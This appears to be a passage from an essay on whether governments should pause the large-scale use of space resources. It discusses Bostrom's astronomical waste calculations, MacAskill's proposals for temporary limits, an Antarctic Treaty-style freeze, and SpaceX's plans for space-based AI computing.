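Governments may not think this way about their rivals. A country that fears domination cares about its share, so 20 per cent of the solar system would be little comfort if a hostile power had the other 80. Some moral views also value the last galaxy as much as the first, such as the view that there should be as many happy lives as possible.

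Even for individuals, it is unclear whether extra resources eventually stop adding much value. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of much more modest means. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom saw no clear reason why the value of these should fall sharply beyond some point. Abundance is therefore a good reason to hold back for leaders who want comfort and safety for their citizens, but a poor one for those who want supremacy or have a plan for the whole universe.

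### What would a delay cost?

Bostrom's essay also contains the best-known argument that delay means losing a vast number of possible lives. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to have about 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could use each star to run 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷, it could run 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay would therefore lose about 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. Even counting only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, delay would lose more than ten trillion lives a second.

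Bostrom concluded that preventing a disaster that would rule out expansion into space matters more than expanding early. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny part of what they offer, while such a disaster would waste all of it. Reducing the risk of one by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

The same arithmetic applies to a pause on taking space resources. If the resources stay usable for a billion years, a 20-year pause loses one fifty-millionth of their total value. The pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing everything by more than one in 50 million. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that many later writers who use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" usually mean what is lost if expansion fails or goes wrong, not what is lost by starting late.

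The calculation depends on counting possible future people as much as living ones. Bostrom also considered the view that our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view speed matters much more, because people alive today may die before the technology that could save them arrives. This is a serious objection to slowing technology in general, but a weaker one to a pause on dismantling asteroids, because such a pause need not delay medical research on Earth.

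A pause would also have to make disaster less likely, and it might not, because governments could spend the 20 years arming rather than negotiating. A leader who expected to lose its share by waiting would not be reassured that the Sun would still be shining afterward.

### MacAskill's case for waiting

MacAskill proposes delaying large-scale extraction and settlement so that early, hurried decisions do not determine the distant future. He offers this as one of many ideas that need more research. Governments could ban the use of certain kinds or quantities of space resources, or require international approval first. They could agree on separate rules for orbits around the Earth, for the rest of the solar system and for other stars. The United States could also set a precedent by limiting itself.

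He suggests that the limits need not apply until an intelligence explosion has begun, or until the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. That would exempt today's satellite companies and make the agreement easier to accept. But after reaching 1 per cent, the space economy would need only seven doublings to overtake an Earth economy that stood still. That would take seven months if it doubled every month. If it doubled every year, it would take about seven years, roughly as long as governments took to agree on the Outer Space Treaty after Luna 2 hit the Moon. Governments would therefore need to settle the limits, and how to enforce them, long before the limits applied.

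He also wants new laws to expire unless governments renew them, for example after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson proposed the same rule for every law, with a limit of 19 years. More recently, the members of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

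The obvious objection to a delay is that if two powers agree to wait and one secretly starts building, the honest one loses. MacAskill acknowledges this problem when he discusses slowing AI development, where a country could speed up and overtake its competitor before the competitor found out. He replies that spies would soon notice, so the two countries would face the same choice repeatedly, and each could respond to cheating by ending its own restraint. Physical industry is easier to watch than software. He imagines that the United States promises to limit how much new power generation it builds each year and keeps its word, and China then does the same.

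This reply depends on the honest country being able to catch up. If it discovers the cheating and starts building three months late, it still gets 46 per cent of the resources when the number of factories doubles every year. If the number doubles every month, it gets only 11 per cent and may have no later chance to punish the cheat. The agreement could reduce this danger by letting each side keep a small working industry in space, much as the Antarctic Treaty let both powers keep their stations. Neither would then start from nothing, though both could also seize resources sooner.

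### What would an Article IV for space freeze?

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty preserved each state's position on sovereignty and prevented new activity from strengthening it. No state has a claim on the Moon to preserve, but states disagree about whether mining counts as appropriation. A similar clause for space could provide that states concede nothing on that question by signing, and that no mine or base built while the clause is in force can support a claim to the site. The United States and China could both accept this without giving up their legal arguments.

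But such a clause would leave most of the energy and materials in space unprotected. In Antarctica, another station mainly gave a country a stronger claim, so removing that legal benefit removed most of the reason to race. In space, the activity itself produces energy and materials. A leader could collect most of the Sun's output without claiming any right to it, and its lack of legal title would not help anyone else.

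| What the clause freezes | What the leader could still do |
|---|---|
| The legal effect of using a place | Take nearly all the resources, without title |
| The amount that each country may use | Build up to the limit |
| Each country's share of the total | Grow as fast as it likes within its share |

Freezing amounts would come closest to MacAskill's proposal. Freezing shares would allow more growth, but governments would have to agree on each country's share. Countries without a space programme would want a share held for them, a kind of reserved right that no state had in Antarctica. The powers with rockets would question leaving room for states that might never reach space.

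Governments would also have to choose a cutoff date for what a space agreement protects. The Antarctic Treaty protected whatever grounds for claiming territory states had when it took effect, 18 months after they signed it, and nobody could change much on the ice in that time. If a space agreement did the same, companies would rush to build before it took effect. Protecting only what existed when negotiations began would be safer.

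MacAskill and Moorhouse want the powers to agree before AGI arrives because nobody yet knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of everything. Once one had won, it would have no reason to share. Eisenhower made a similar argument about space in 1960.

Antarctica is a partial counterexample. By 1959 everyone knew which two countries had the largest programmes, and those countries still agreed, though they were giving up little. When more is at stake, the timing of a deal probably matters most for a leader who values resources in proportion to their amount, because it will refuse any guaranteed share smaller than its chance of winning. A leader with strongly diminishing returns could still accept a deal when nearly sure of winning, as the table of guaranteed shares shows.

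Expiry dates make this harder. An agreement that ended after 20 years would come up for renewal when everyone knew who was ahead, and the leader could let it lapse. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might one day enforce treaties, for example by controlling automated armies that could not break the terms. That could make an agreement last even if both sides came to regret it. Governments would therefore have to choose between a temporary agreement that a leader might wait out and a permanent one that nobody could correct.

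### If the leader is a company

Neither superpower had to worry in 1958 that a private firm would take Antarctica. In February 2026, SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, in a deal that reportedly valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion, according to Scientific American. SpaceX then sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that SpaceX told investors it intends to build AI satellites on the Moon from lunar materials, launch them with an electromagnetic track instead of rockets, and perhaps export minerals.

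SpaceX leads in rockets but not in AI. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that selling computing power to others has become one of SpaceX's most lucrative businesses. The company with the best models would therefore need another company's rockets, and SpaceX may need to get its models from elsewhere. That makes a grab for space by one company less likely, unless it comes to lead in both fields or joins forces with the other.

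Some of the old reasons for restraint are stronger for a company, which has to pay its bills and has no army to protect a mine. SpaceX made an operating loss of $143 million in its first quarter as a public company. Other reasons are weaker. Davidson expects a company to act with more unity than a country, and Musk held about 85 per cent of SpaceX's votes before the share sale. Part of his pay depends on data centres in space with 100 terawatts of capacity, about five times the world's current power use.

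Lawyers also disagree about whether a company could own land in space. *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*, an opinion article in City AM, sets out the argument that by forbidding national appropriation, the Outer Space Treaty implicitly allows private appropriation. But ownership is worth little unless a government enforces it, and a government that enforced private ownership of a crater would be deciding who may use part of the Moon, which looks a lot like national appropriation.

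For now, American companies also need their government's permission. Heffernan (2026), in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, an article on an investors' website, reports that the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, has approved SpaceX's plan for a million of them. Together they could carry 175 gigawatts of AI computing, less than 1 per cent of the power the world uses. Even the full network would therefore use a tiny share of the Sun's energy, though it would occupy many orbits. The government could make later licences conditional on a limit much faster than it could agree a treaty. But the limit would apply only to companies under American control, and a Chinese competitor could keep building.
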